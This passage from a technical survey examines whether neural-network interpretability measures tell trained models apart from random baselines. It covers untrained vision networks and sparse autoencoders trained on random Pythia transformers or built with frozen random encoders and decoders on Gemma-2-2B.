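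Untrained and trained networks also differ in ways that counting number-selective units doesn't show. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that the number-selective units in an untrained network mostly preferred numbers near the ends of the range, and that their responses were more variable than those in the trained network. The trained network had more units that responded most to numbers in the middle of the range, a pattern also found in monkey neurons.

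According to Brandes and colleagues, *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity* found that units selected with dot displays did no better than chance at indicating number in realistic images. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Visual number sense for real-world scenes*, made mosaics of one to seven photographs. As the number of photographs rose, the average activity of a trained AlexNet's 1,000 output units increased and its variation between mosaics decreased. They did not find this pattern in an untrained AlexNet.

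Researchers are still proposing new labels for units in untrained networks. Cho (2026), in *Multiple numerical representations within single units of deep neural networks*, builds on reports that some of these units respond most strongly to particular ratios or differences between numbers.

### How random filters produce selective units

Random weights scramble an image less than one might expect. Take a filter w whose weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². For two image patches x and y, averaging over many such filters gives

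average of (w·x − w·y)² = σ²‖x − y‖²

Patches with similar pixels therefore tend to produce similar activations. A ReLU preserves much of this structure. If the angle between two patches is θ, the cosine similarity of their activations across a very wide random ReLU layer is

[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

Applying the formula twice gives the similarity after two layers:

| Similarity of the inputs | After one layer | After two layers |
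|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The pairs keep their order, but the differences between them shrink. Random layers therefore preserve groups of images that already look alike, but do little to group images of the same object that look different. The earlier cluster model for random directions also applies to untrained networks, except that the clusters come from the pixels.

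Colour preferences arise very easily. Over a patch of plain colour with red, green and blue values R, G and B, a filter's output is

R·s₁ + G·s₂ + B·s₃

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the sums of the filter's weights for the three colours. With random weights these are just three random numbers, so every filter favours some colours over others. In a layer with dozens of filters, one of them will probably favour red.

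Edges and textures are almost as easy to find. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with one random 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby positions are active. That pattern is constant across a plain area and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the saliency map without any training. The filter's activations are also constant over plain areas and vary over edges and textures. Their average after the ReLU will differ between, say, fine stripes and large spots.

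A preference for a middle number can arise when a unit adds up simpler responses. KAIST's account of the work by Kim and colleagues describes number tuning as a combination of units whose activity rises with number and units whose activity falls. Here is an invented example:

| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising unit | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Falling unit | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
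| Sum minus 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

The combined unit appears to detect the number four, although neither of its inputs does. If the random weight on one input were much larger than the other, the unit's response would peak at an end of the range instead. That may be why untrained units so often respond most strongly to the smallest or largest numbers.

The number of face-selective units found also depends on how many units are searched. A deep random unit combines light and dark from different parts of the picture, so it acts as a crude template. Most of these templates match faces no better than they match chairs or horns, but a few will match faces best. A rate of 0.58% would give one or two face-selective units among 256, but about 250 among 43,264. Counting every position as a separate unit gives each filter 169 chances to be face-selective. The test images were aligned, so the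 same filter could fall on an eye at one position and a chin at another.

Baek and colleagues found that classes whose images grouped more tightly in the untrained conv5 tended to have more units that preferred them. The correlation was 0.585, so clustering accounted for about a third of the variation between classes in the number of these units. They proposed that objects with a simple, distinctive layout form tighter groups and so are more likely to get a selective unit by chance.

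### Which labels have needed training

An untrained baseline matters most for units labelled by colour, texture or amount of edge, because random filters can produce these preferences without training. Zhou and colleagues found that 55 of the 57 units people could interpret in the first layer of a trained AlexNet had colour or texture labels. The labels alone don't show whether training made those units more selective, though it may well have.

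Units in an untrained network can also qualify for a few labels that sound more sophisticated, such as "face" or "four dots". This happens when the images are aligned or simple, there are thousands of candidate units, and the criterion accepts a slight preference. A researcher who finds such a unit in a trained network should show that its preference is stronger than that of any unit in an equally large untrained layer, or that it persists on more varied images.

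Detectors of objects and parts in ordinary photographs have so far needed training, at least by the IoU test. Of the 194 interpretable units in the trained AlexNet's conv5, 114 had object labels, and the training curve suggests that almost none of these would have passed at the start. This doesn't contradict the face experiments, because a unit at one position can respond slightly more to centred faces on average and still have almost no overlap with the faces in a street scene. Gale and colleagues suspected that studies of single units disagreed partly because their measures of selectivity weren't comparable. Running the IoU test and the face test on the same networks, before and after training, would show how much of the apparent conflict comes from the difference in measures.

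## Training sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights

A random filter can look like a detector for red because it largely preserves the colours of an image. A random language model can similarly preserve information about the words in its input. An SAE latent might therefore get a clear label and a high score only because it tracks an input word, which it could do even if the model had learned nothing.

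Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, a test similar to the one Adebayo and colleagues had applied to saliency maps. The paper was released in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and appeared at ICLR in 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The new title shifts the emphasis from SAEs to the scores, which fits most of the evidence better.

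### Five versions of the same model

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also released the weights from before training. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights | Vector for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned weights in each matrix | Learned |
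| Fully re-randomized | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned weights in each matrix | Random, but the same whenever the token occurs |
| Step 0 | Random, as they were at initialization | Random, but the same whenever the token occurs |
| Control | Learned | New random noise every time the token occurs |

Step 0 is the most literal version of a model that has learned nothing. But training also changes the size of the weights, and therefore how much each block adds to the residual stream. Re-randomizing keeps the trained sizes and removes only the learned arrangement of the weights. The version with learned embeddings retains some learning, since words with similar meanings can still have similar vectors. The control is there to check that scores fall to chance when the activations carry no information about which words are in the text.

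Heap and colleagues trained the SAEs normally in all five versions, using the residual stream and 100 million tokens of web text. They used TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty and instead keep the k most active latents on each token, here 32, and set the others to zero. Korznikov and colleagues instead keep the trained transformer and fix parts of the SAE at random values.

Each SAE had 64 latents for every coordinate of the residual stream. Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 coordinates, so its SAEs had 262,144 latents, about five times the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Pythia-70M, the smallest model, has 512 coordinates, so its SAEs had 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

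The researchers trained an SAE on every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B. They then sampled 100 latents at random from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model write a label for each one and score it.

### Fuzzing, detection and simulation

One latent in layer 24 of the fully re-randomized Pythia-6.9B activates on the word "vegetables" and is labeled as responding to that word. There are three common ways to score such a label.

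Cunningham and colleagues used simulation scoring, which measures how well a language model's predicted activations for each token correlate with the real ones. If a unit activates only on "vegetables" in a sentence about eating five servings of vegetables a day, a good prediction would be high on that word and zero everywhere else.

Detection scoring is an easier task in which the language model reads a whole unmarked passage and predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in it. Fuzzing also requires a yes-or-no answer, but it marks particular tokens with special characters, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right place. A correct example would mark "vegetables" and an incorrect one might mark "servings".

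The label "text about food" could do well on detection, because passages containing "vegetables" are usually about food. It would do worse on fuzzing, because it gives no reason to reject a mark on "servings". Fuzzing therefore tests whether a label identifies the right tokens, as simulation does, but it doesn't require predicting a number for each one.

Detection and fuzzing are also cheaper. EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could label and score 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with Llama 3.1 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

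Heap and colleagues reported both scores as AUROC. Suppose the language model's confidence that the marks are right is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 for three correct examples, and 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05 for three incorrect ones. The correct example has the higher confidence in eight of the nine possible correct-incorrect pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

### How the random models scored

The fuzzing curves for trained and random models were similar across model sizes, while the control was close to chance. Detection gave the same picture. The paper shows these results mainly as curves, but it also lists individual scores for two randomly sampled latents from each of eight layers of Pythia-6.9B. The averages for those 16 latents are:

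| Version | Layers 0–12 | Layers 16–28 | All 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Fully re-randomized | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

For the first four versions, the averages in the last column have standard errors of roughly 0.03, so the differences among them could easily be noise. The trained model might still have a small advantage, but a large one is unlikely. Keeping the learned embeddings made no visible difference.

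The trained model's lower average in later layers is based on only eight latents, but Heap and colleagues saw the same decline in their larger sample. From these scores alone, an analyst could conclude that the late layers of a random transformer are easier to interpret than those of a trained one.

Scores generally rose with model size in every version except the control. They fell with depth in the three smallest models but not in Pythia-1B. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents become more specific as SAEs get larger. This may be partly because an SAE for Pythia-70M doesn't have enough latents to give every token its own, so some latents may have to cover several unrelated words, which makes them harder to label.

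The random models also resembled the trained one on measures of reconstruction. The SAEs reconstructed the control's activations worst, and their errors tended to grow with depth on the control but shrink on the other versions. The re-randomized models were closer to the trained model than the step-0 model was, probably because they kept the magnitude of the trained weights.

One common measure of SAE quality doesn't make sense for a random model. The loss-recovered score tests how well the language model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations:

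loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

L is the model's average prediction error, measured with the activations set to zero, replaced by the SAE's reconstruction, or left unchanged. In a trained model these three errors might be 10.5, 3.0 and 2.5, which gives a score of (10.5 − 3.0)/(10.5 − 2.5), or about 0.94. A random model predicts no better than guessing, which gives an error of about 10.8 with 50,000 tokens. Its errors might be 10.82, 10.93 and 10.90, and the score would then be −0.11/−0.08, or about 1.4. That would normally mean the SAE had recovered more than all of the model's predictive ability, but a random model has none to recover, so the score is only a ratio of two small chance differences.

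Heap and colleagues checked whether their settings explained the similar interpretability scores. The scores were still similar when they trained SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M on a billion tokens, and when they varied the number of latents and the value of k for Pythia-160M. For Pythia-1B they also tried very small SAEs, with two latents per coordinate and four active at a time. These reconstructed the activations much worse, but their labels scored about the same. Training on only a million tokens did lower the scores, slightly in the earliest layers and sharply in deeper ones.

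### Why labels can be true of a random model

In a random transformer, "vegetables" still has the same starting vector every time it occurs. Each block adds to that vector, and part of what it adds depends only on the token, so that part is also the same each time. An SAE can learn a latent for this recurring direction. The label "active on the word 'vegetables'" is then correct and easy for a language model to apply.

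Random vectors are also easy to tell apart in a large space. Two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 1/64, or 0.016. Even among 50,000 other tokens, the one whose vector is closest to that of "vegetables" will usually have a similarity of only about 0.07. A latent that points along the vector for "vegetables" can therefore stay inactive for nearly every other token with a modest threshold. Context reduces this separation in later layers but evidently doesn't eliminate it.

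The control has learned weights but scores at chance, because none of its tokens has a recurring vector that a latent could match. The scores therefore depend on the words' identities, and they barely change when everything the model has learned is removed. A lookup table with one latent per word would probably score close to 1 without a transformer.

Some high scores are harder to explain. One latent in layer 16 of the fully re-randomized model is most active on the fragment "cou", in "couple" and in French words such as "Découvrir". Its label is "Polite expressions of gratitude", and its fuzzing AUROC is 0.946. The labeller may have seen other examples where the latent responded to something else, but the label doesn't describe the latent's top exemplars. High scores for individual latents therefore also need to be checked against the text that activates them.

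### Measuring how many words activate a latent

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random models had simpler latents, which the average score would hide. They measured this with token entropy. For each latent, they added up its activation on each distinct token across its top exemplars and calculated how widely the total was spread:

H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. Some invented examples:

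| Shares of the activation | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All on "vegetables" | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| 90% on "vegetables", 10% on "fruit" | 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 | 0.33 |
| 25% on each of four words | 4 × 0.25 × 1.386 | 1.39 |

The published entropy values seem to be on a compressed scale, since some latents have an entropy of only about 0.5 even though each of their five printed examples has a different active token. The values can still be compared with one another.

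In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer. Among the 16 sampled latents from Pythia-6.9B, it averaged 0.14 in layers 0–12 and 0.52 in layers 16–28. In all three random versions, both averages were between 0.07 and 0.16. This fits the idea that a trained transformer gradually combines words into broader properties, while a random one mostly keeps passing along the words themselves.

Entropy doesn't measure abstraction on its own, because a latent can be active on many words for no reason. The control's latents had high entropy in every layer, averaging 0.54. It is more informative to look at entropy and fuzzing scores together:

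- Nine of the 16 trained latents had an entropy above 0.4. Their average AUROC was 0.80.
- All 16 control latents had an entropy above 0.4. Their average AUROC was 0.49.
- None of the 48 latents from the random versions had an entropy above 0.4. The two with the highest entropy, 0.35 and 0.37, had AUROCs of only 0.62 and 0.66.

One of the trained latents responded to the beginnings of surnames, with an entropy of 0.64 and an AUROC of 0.90. Nothing similar appears in the random sample. Heap and colleagues also made scatter plots of all the sampled latents and found that, in random models, latents that responded to more words generally got worse scores. This relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some latents had both high entropy and high scores. The average score hides this difference because it counts a latent for one word as much as a latent for surnames.

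Entropy can also miss sophisticated latents. Bricken and colleagues found that one of their SAEs had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in different contexts. In another SAE, a latent responded to "the" in mathematical writing. Such a latent has an entropy close to zero, even though it detects mathematical writing as well as the word. An analyst could distinguish it from a latent that detects only the word by checking how often each is active when the word occurs. The word alone would explain a latent that is active on every "the", but not one that is active on only 2% of them, nearly all in mathematical text.

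### Preserving sparse structure or creating it

SAEs work best on activations that are sums of a few directions from a much larger set. Heap and colleagues proposed two reasons why a random transformer might have activations like this. The input may already have this structure, and random layers may preserve it, or random layers may create some of it.

The argument for preservation is simplest for a single weight matrix. Suppose that an input x is the sum of a few active features:

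x = Dz + noise

The columns of D are the features' directions, and z is a long list of numbers that are mostly close to zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so the output is just as sparse a combination as the input. If "vegetables" contributed the direction d before the multiplication, it contributes Wd afterwards. (A badly chosen W could squash different directions together, but a random square matrix usually won't merge them completely.)

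This algebra no longer holds with a ReLU, so Heap and colleagues tried an example small enough to plot. They took 10,000 samples of three features, which were usually small but occasionally very large, and compressed them into two dimensions. When one feature is large and the others are small, a point lies along that feature's direction, so the data form a star with several arms. After the points passed through a random two-layer network with a ReLU, the arms remained and fewer points lay between them. This suggested that a random network may sharpen sparse structure as well as preserve it.

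They then ran a larger test with 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. They passed the data through a random two-layer network and trained SAEs on both the inputs and the outputs. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation as the data. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAEs recovered the true feature directions of the inputs almost perfectly.

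The researchers didn't know the true directions for the outputs, so they measured how many active latents an SAE needed to reach a given reconstruction quality. The SAE needed far fewer active latents for structured inputs than for noise inputs. The gap was much smaller for the outputs. The random network made its output fairly sparse whether or not the input contained any features.

They repeated the test on GloVe, a set of ready-made word vectors, and on Pythia's token embeddings. The word vectors were easier to reconstruct sparsely than matching noise, but the advantage was smaller than for the artificial data. Both the word vectors and the noise became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

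Heap and colleagues left open which of the two effects matters more in a random transformer, and both could contribute to reconstruction. A good sparse reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found real features, because a random layer can give noise some of the same structure.

A sparse direction can get an accurate label only if it corresponds to something in the text. In the control, noise passes through the many layers of a trained transformer, and the labels still score at chance. This suggests that sparsity created by the network isn't enough for good labels, and that they depend on the network preserving the identity of words. The test is imperfect because the control's layers are trained, not random.

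### Tests on which random weights do worse

Bricken and colleagues had already trained an SAE on a random model in 2023. They took their one-layer language model and shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, which keeps the same weights but destroys their arrangement. Many of the latents responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable kinds of text, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find a sensible explanation for these. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the words alone would.

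This result is compatible with what Heap and colleagues found, although the two seem opposed. Both studies found many single-token latents in random models. Heap and colleagues averaged over all the sampled latents, so the single-token ones kept the score high. Bricken and colleagues set those aside and judged the rest by eye. They knew that the model was random and reported no score for the remaining latents, so their result is less precise than a blind comparison would have been.

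Bricken and colleagues also found latents that respond to a single token in the trained model, mostly when the SAE had few latents, so finding such latents doesn't prove that a model is random. They think that one latent for the letter "P" may represent many features that respond to "P" in different contexts, and that a larger SAE can separate these features.

Another approach is to test how a latent affects the model's output. An SAE is trained only on a layer's activations, without using the weights of later layers. If a latent is active on Arabic text and also makes Arabic tokens more likely to come next, the match can't simply be the result of the SAE reflecting patterns in its training data.

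Bricken and colleagues tested this match by giving a language model only a latent's label and asking it whether particular tokens were among those the latent promoted most. Half of the tokens were from that group, and the rest were random. The model was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons. In a fully random transformer, the words that activate a latent should be unrelated to the words it promotes, so accuracy should be close to 50%. Running this test on the models that Heap and colleagues used would show whether it distinguishes trained from random transformers where fuzzing doesn't.

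Board games let researchers choose concepts that a single token can't reveal. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two language models, one trained on 20 million Othello games and the other on 16 million chess games. Both models were given only lists of moves, never the board. The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers and looked for latents that matched facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3".

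They used two measures. Coverage takes each fact, finds the latent that best predicts it, and averages the results over all the facts. It measures each prediction by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the latent's active positions where the fact is true) with recall (the share of the positions where the fact is true that activate the latent):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

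Board reconstruction is stricter. It selects the latents that predict some fact with a precision of at least 0.95 on 1,000 games, then uses only those to rebuild the boards in 1,000 other games.

SAEs trained on versions of the models with random weights did clearly worse at these tasks. This makes sense because the answer usually depends on much more than the current token. In chess, "Nf3" means that a knight has just moved to f3, but the knight may no longer be there twenty moves later. In Othello, one move can flip discs across the board. A trained model can learn to track these changes, but a latent that only recognizes the current token can't.

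Coverage still needs a random baseline because a useless latent can score well above zero. If a particular square holds a black disc in a quarter of all positions, a latent that is always active has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.5/1.25, or 0.4. Searching thousands of latents for the best match can raise the chance level further. A high score on board reconstruction is more convincing because its precision requirement excludes the always-active latent, but researchers have to know in advance which facts to look for. The same SAEs also had many latents for surface properties such as particular tokens, and neither measure would count those latents.

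### Objections to the result

Soon after the paper's first version appeared, commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* debated whether it undermined research on SAEs. One view, attributed to the SAE researcher Leo Gao, was that the evaluation methods were at fault and that latents from random networks would prove much worse in quality. Another commenter pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest kind to label, and that the three random examples they had seen in the paper's appendix were all of this kind.

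The entropy results largely support both objections, which explain the result but don't make it less important. Researchers had used the same kinds of scores as evidence that SAEs find meaningful features in trained models. If a feature can score highly just by detecting a word, these scores are weaker evidence than they seemed, even if the SAEs are good.

When Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE latents with random directions and residual axes within a single trained model, the latents had their largest advantage in the early layers and almost none in the last. Heap and colleagues found that latents in the early layers of trained models are the most tied to single tokens, so part of the early advantage could come from SAEs being good at isolating single tokens. Comparing only latents and directions that respond to a similar range of tokens would help settle this.

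In the first version of their paper, Heap and colleagues suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the later version, they wrote more cautiously that SAEs may well capture more from trained transformers than from random ones, and that average interpretability scores can't establish whether they do. They recommended treating the usual scores as useful but insufficient, and running random baselines routinely.

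The experiments also cover only one family of models (Pythia), one text dataset and one language model as labeller and scorer. Newer models might have a larger share of latents that respond to context. A stronger labeller could describe complex latents better. That would help the trained model more than the random ones, since a label for a single word can hardly be improved.

Repeating the comparison on a small model takes little compute. On a single A100 graphics card, the experiments took about one hour per version for Pythia-70M, about ten hours for Pythia-1B, and about 70 hours for Pythia-6.9B. Adding one random baseline to a study of Pythia-6.9B's size therefore roughly doubles the compute required.

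## Fixing parts of a sparse autoencoder at random values

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and held part of the SAE at random values, the reverse of what Heap and colleagues did. If an SAE does equally well on a test with and without its learned directions, a good result on that test is not evidence that the SAE has found the right directions.

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues reported that their random baselines matched ordinary SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). They concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the version for the machine-learning conference ICML later that year, they kept the same numbers but concluded only that the tests were insufficient to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They also attributed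 a poor result on artificial data to three of the four kinds of SAE they had tried, whereas in the February abstract they had attributed it to SAEs in general. They kept the narrower position in the latest version, from November 2026.

### What each baseline can still learn

Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by restricting either the encoder, which sets when each latent is active, or the decoder, which supplies the directions:

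| Baseline | What stays random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Decoder | Every decoder direction | The encoder |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Every decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction | The encoder, and the decoder within that limit |
| Frozen Encoder | The encoder's weights | The decoder directions |

The Frozen Encoder is the baseline most similar to the 2013 test of random directions, because each latent's activation is a dot product between the layer's activations and a random vector, with weak values set to zero. In the other two baselines, training determines when each latent is active.

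The researchers drew the random vectors in two ways. The isotropic method makes all directions equally likely. The covariance-matched method draws from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, so the vectors tend to lean towards the directions in which the activations vary most. A covariance-matched dictionary therefore contains some information about the trained model, so outperforming it is a stricter test of what the SAE has learned.

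In the main experiment, using covariance matching instead of isotropic vectors raised the share of variance that the Frozen Decoder explained from 43% to 57%, but lowered the Frozen Encoder's share from 48% to 11%. Directions that match the covariance of the activations help a decoder reconstruct them, but in an encoder they may produce many latents that are active on the same inputs. The Frozen Encoder lost much less in the two other layers the researchers tested, so the size of this effect depends on the layer. The main results use covariance matching for the Frozen Decoder and isotropic vectors for the other two baselines.

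### Scores on a trained language model

The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 2,304 coordinates in its residual stream. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, or 32 per coordinate. Training each SAE on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on one A100 graphics card.

The researchers compared two common kinds of SAE. BatchTopK works like TopK but limits the number of active latents across a batch, so some tokens can have more than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold below which it is inactive. The results here are for BatchTopK with an average of 160 active latents per token:

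| Version | Explained variance | Auto-interpretability | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | – | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | About 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The dash stands for scores that the paper presents as a chart.

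Explained variance measures reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − (total squared reconstruction error) / (total squared distance of the activations from their mean)

To measure auto-interpretability, the researchers sampled 200 latents from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each latent from up to 15 of its top-activating passages, then used the label to predict which of 100 other passages activated the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions. Half of the 100 passages activated the latent, so guessing would give 0.5.

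Sparse probing tests whether a single latent can identify a concept such as positive sentiment. The researchers picked the latent whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, then trained a classifier on that latent alone. Here too, guessing would give a score of 0.5.

A test called RAVEL measures causal editing. The researchers encode the model's activations for a sentence about Paris, replace some of the latent values with those for Tokyo, and decode the result back into the model. Training selects which latents to replace. A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

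Each headline number comes from the baseline that did best on that test. The interpretability and causal editing numbers are from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and the sparse probing number is from the Frozen Decoder. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on all three tests. The Soft-Frozen Decoder was 0.06 behind on sparse probing, and the Frozen Decoder was 0.17 behind on causal editing.

A random dictionary reconstructs activations surprisingly well. Picking 160 isotropic directions blindly would explain 160/2,304 of the variance on average, or 7%, however the activations were distributed. The isotropic Frozen Decoder explained 43%. Most of that 43% must come from the trained encoder, which chooses suitable directions for each token from a very large set. Korznikov and colleagues suggest the same explanation but don't claim to have confirmed it.

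### Interpretability scores that ignore the decoder

The labelling test doesn't use the decoder. The labeller is given only passages on which a latent is active, and the scorer predicts only whether the latent is active on other passages. In both baselines that restrict the decoder, the encoder can still learn freely, so their latents can become active on meaningful inputs in the usual way. Their high scores therefore show that the test can't detect a bad decoder, and the comparison of 0.87 with 0.90 isn't evidence that random latents are nearly as easy to label as learned ones.

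Chanin (2026) demonstrated this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The study shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE with 16,384 latents for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent kept its activations but received another latent's direction. It also built an SAE with a random encoder and decoder, and tuned its threshold until about as many latents were active as in the trained SAE.

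| SAE | Auto-interpretability | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Trained, with decoder shuffled | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 |
| Random encoder and decoder | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder ruined causal editing but left the sparse probing and auto-interpretability scores unchanged, so those two scores depend only on the encoder. Randomizing the encoder as well lowered both by about 0.1, many times the variation between repeated runs.

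The Frozen Encoder is the only one of the three baselines by Korznikov and colleagues that tests whether random latents are easy to label. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. The trained SAE did much better, but 30% is still far more than guessing would produce, because a scorer that guessed on 100 passages would get more than 70 right less than once in a thousand attempts. Some random directions in a trained layer pick out something that can be named, as Szegedy and colleagues found with images.

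The paper also gives examples of baseline latents with convincing labels, such as time expressions about future events and deadlines, or words for kindness and other good qualities in people. The researchers chose these from the best-scoring of the 200 sampled latents. Like the rows of images in 2013, these examples show that such latents exist, but not how common they are.

The Frozen Encoder did fairly well on sparse probing. The researchers also tested layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, for a total of six comparisons across the two kinds of SAE. With the 0.5 expected from guessing subtracted from both scores, the isotropic Frozen Encoder reached 61% to 80% of the trained SAE's score. The fully random SAE in Chanin's study reached 68% with five latents.

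Korznikov and colleagues attribute much of this to the size of the dictionary. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/48, or 0.02, in magnitude. Among 73,728 random directions, the one closest to a given concept will usually have a similarity of about 0.09, which is still nearly perpendicular but over four times the typical value. That may be enough for a weak classifier if the model separates the two classes widely. Trained SAEs benefit from the same search, so their scores need to be compared with a baseline that has equally many latents.

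The researchers also compared trained and fully random SAEs on images, using CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They looked at photographs from four points in each latent's ranking of activations, not just the top exemplars. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The researchers judged the photographs by eye and gave no score, so the comparison shares some weaknesses with the 2013 experiment.

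### How far a direction can move at a cosine of 0.8

The Soft-Frozen Decoder's causal editing score of 0.728 is the strongest result in the paper, because causal editing depends on the decoder. The score matches the trained SAE's 0.720 even though every decoder direction stays close to a random one. How much this undermines the causal editing test depends on what "close" means in 2,304 dimensions.

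Let r be a latent's random starting direction and d its direction after training, both of length 1. At the limit of what the baseline allows,

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is a direction of length 1 perpendicular to r. The lengths are consistent because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can choose u freely, and there are 2,303 dimensions to choose from. The learned part can therefore have a length of 0.6 and make up 36% of the squared length of d.

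Suppose the model has a feature with direction y. At the start, a latent's cosine similarity with y is typically about 0.02. If training points u towards y, the similarity rises to about 0.6, nearly thirty times higher. A latent whose random start happened to be the closest of the 73,728, at 0.09, could reach

0.8 × 0.09 + 0.6 × √(1 − 0.09²) = 0.67

Korznikov and colleagues used a different calculation to argue that these SAEs can't be learning meaningful directions. All the directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a given start form a small cap on the surface of a sphere. For a sphere in n dimensions and m latents, the chance that a given feature lies inside at least one cap is at most

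m × exp(−n × 0.8² / 2)

With n = 2,304 and m = 73,728, this is about 5 × 10⁻³¹⁶, which is zero for any practical purpose.

The bound is correct, but it only rules out an exact match between a latent and an arbitrary feature. Partial matches are still easy to reach. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a latent to turn 36.9 degrees from its starting direction, and a similarity of 0.6 with a feature corresponds to an angle of 53.1 degrees. The two angles add up to 90 degrees, so any latent that starts within 90 degrees of a feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. About half of all latents meet that condition for any given feature.

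A group of latents that each partly match a feature could also represent it more cleanly than any one of them does. Suppose four latents are equally active, and each has a learned part of length 0.6 pointing along y and a random part of length 0.8. The learned parts add up to a length of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, while the random parts, which are nearly perpendicular to each other, add up to only about √4 × 0.8 = 1.6.

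The researchers varied the limit to see whether their result depended on it. The table also includes the isotropic Frozen Decoder, which can't move, and the fully trained SAE, which has no limit.

| Minimum cosine similarity | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Frozen Decoder) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
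| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues compared the three middle rows with the trained SAE and concluded that the tests are surprisingly insensitive to how tightly the decoder is restricted. For causal editing, the top row suggests a different conclusion. Letting each direction move by just 18 degrees, the limit at 0.95, closes three-quarters of the gap between a fully random decoder and a trained one. This small movement therefore seems to matter a great deal, and the baseline's success is poor evidence that random directions are enough. Sparse probing shows no such jump, as expected, since it doesn't use the decoder.

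In an SAE with a Soft-Frozen Decoder, no latent can point exactly along an arbitrary feature, yet the SAE does as well on the causal editing test as an unrestricted one. Good editing results therefore don't show that each latent points in the direction of a feature.

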